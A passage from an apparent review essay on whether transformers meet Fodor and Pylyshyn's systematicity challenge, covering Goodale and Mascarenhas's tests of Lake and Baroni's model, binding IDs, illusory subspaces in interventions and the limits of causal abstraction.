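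The word "only" is also somewhat odd, because a theory that explains where the symbols come from adds more than a choice of hardware. Smolensky and colleagues say that finding their proposed mechanisms in trained models would vindicate symbolic theory, but they add that purely symbolic systems have not yet learned such mechanisms from data.

The dilemma also assumes that one can tell when a network contains the classical parts. In a full tensor product, every number in the table can contribute to every filler, so Ann can be recovered without being a separate part. Researchers have disagreed about whether that is enough to make Ann a constituent since Smolensky first proposed the tensor product scheme. The evidence from trained transformers is, if anything, closer to what classicists wanted. Wu and colleagues could replace the number in a vector and leave the variable's name largely unchanged,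 as one would expect if the two were separable parts.

### The systematicity challenge today

Goodale and Mascarenhas reject the idea that neural networks have already met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They criticise a much-discussed 2023 paper in *Nature* by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who trained a transformer on many tiny artificial languages. Some words in these languages stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them. If "fep" stands for a disc of a certain colour and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three such discs. Each prompt contains examples from a new language and a query that combines its words in a new way. Lake and Baroni reported that their model was about as systematic as people.

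Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the best version of that model on 100 randomly generated queries, trying every assignment of words to colours. It answered 51 of the queries correctly under every assignment and 25 under none. One of the failed queries differs from a query the model had mastered only in which colour comes first. The model gave the intended answer to it in 46 per cent of cases, or 70 per cent counting a second possible reading. The choice of words and colours should make no difference, but accuracy on this query was 62 per cent when green was the colour that the examples had never combined with an operation, and 16 per cent when it was yellow.

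In the training languages, every operation produced between two and eight discs. The model couldn't learn from examples to turn one disc into nine, or even to leave it unchanged. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without operations that produce four discs, it couldn't reliably learn those either, although its training included operations that produce three and five.

This is convincing evidence against the claim for this particular model. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude more broadly that current networks with generic designs neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity, but their experiments are too limited to support that conclusion. They tested small models with a fixed vocabulary, each trained on a single task, and no large language models. They also didn't give their new queries to people, though they strongly suspect that people would do better.

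Fodor and Pylyshyn's philosophical point doesn't depend on these numbers, because they had asked for an explanation and Lake and Baroni measured behaviour. The findings about mechanisms provide an explanation, at least for individual models. If a model uses the same IDs and the same heads whichever names appear, its ability to handle both "Ann loves pie" and "Pete loves pie" isn't a coincidence, because the same parts process both sentences, much as in a classical system.

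The mechanisms don't explain why a transformer develops these parts. Li and Webb's models reached high accuracy with or without a role signal that works for any token, and whether they developed one depended largely on how varied their training data was. Goodale and Mascarenhas could take this as support, since a property that depends on the data doesn't follow from the architecture. But they concede that classical systems aren't automatically systematic either, because one can write symbolic rules that allow only *a* in the first place of a relation. They dismiss such rules as contrived, and a defender of neural networks can say something similar about narrow training data. The disagreement is then about whether a system's learning history may count as part of the explanation, which Fodor and Pylyshyn looked for in the architecture alone.

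### From interventions to algorithms

All of this assumes that the mechanisms are what researchers say they are. Much of the evidence comes from interventions on subspaces, which can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues (2023) called attention to this problem of illusory subspaces, and a two-coordinate vector is enough to illustrate it.

Suppose the first coordinate of a vector is 1 when the answer should be Ann and −1 when it should be Pete, but no later component reads it. The second coordinate can change the answer, but it is 0 in both cases. If we copy only the part of the vector that lies along the diagonal, halfway between the two coordinate axes, from an Ann prompt into a Pete prompt, the Pete vector changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active, so the answer may change to Ann. The diagonal direction then seems to carry the answer, although the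 model normally finds it without using either coordinate.

Copying the whole vector can reveal this illusion, since it gives (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged. The risk is greatest when researchers search for a direction that has the desired effect on the output, because the search will favor the diagonal. Feng and Steinhardt obtained their ID vectors by averaging differences between activations, without looking at the answers, so this illusion is less likely in their case.

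A more general difficulty is defining what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The usual definition comes from a framework called causal abstraction. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, there must be a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's variables such that changing a variable and changing the corresponding state have matching effects. Whether a network meets this definition depends on which mappings are allowed. For example, a network might memorise a million stories about who loves which food and represent each only by a row number. An unrestricted mapping could translate row 4,812 as "Ann is bound to pie", and translate the instruction "bind Pete to pie instead" as a jump to the row of the story in which Pete loves pie. Every intervention would have the predicted effect, even though the network contained no bindings and the mapping supplied all the structure.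 Sutter and colleagues (2025) studied causal abstraction without limits on the mapping, and argue that the test is then uninformative because almost any network can pass it for almost any algorithm.

The experiments in the previous sections mostly copy whole vectors or work with a few linear directions, which leaves much less room for this. Testing on new items helps even more. In the imaginary network, a mapping for half of the rows doesn't help predict the other half, but real ID vectors also work for names that weren't used to estimate them. This is a good reason to think the structure is in the model, though another algorithm with the same intermediate results could fit equally well.

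Researchers also tend to study prompts that the model answers correctly, as Prakash and colleagues did with their 80 stories. Millière and Buckner describe how errors could provide a stricter test. When a model answers wrongly, researchers can check whether the supposed representation had the wrong value and whether correcting it fixes the answer. The work on boxes came close to this test by erasing the removal tag.

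The prompts are another limitation. Nearly all come from templates, with short sentences in a fixed order. This makes clean comparisons possible but also lets a model rely on regularities that ordinary text doesn't have, such as every clause containing exactly one name and one food. A mechanism that handles 20 such clauses may play a smaller part in processing a novel or a legal contract.

Interventions also require access to a model's activations, so those in the previous sections were done on open models with at most 72 billion parameters, or on much smaller models trained for the purpose. The largest commercial models are far more capable, and they may use the same mechanisms more precisely or use different ones. Both are plausible, since binding IDs became more reliable in larger models while induction heads became less important for learning from examples.
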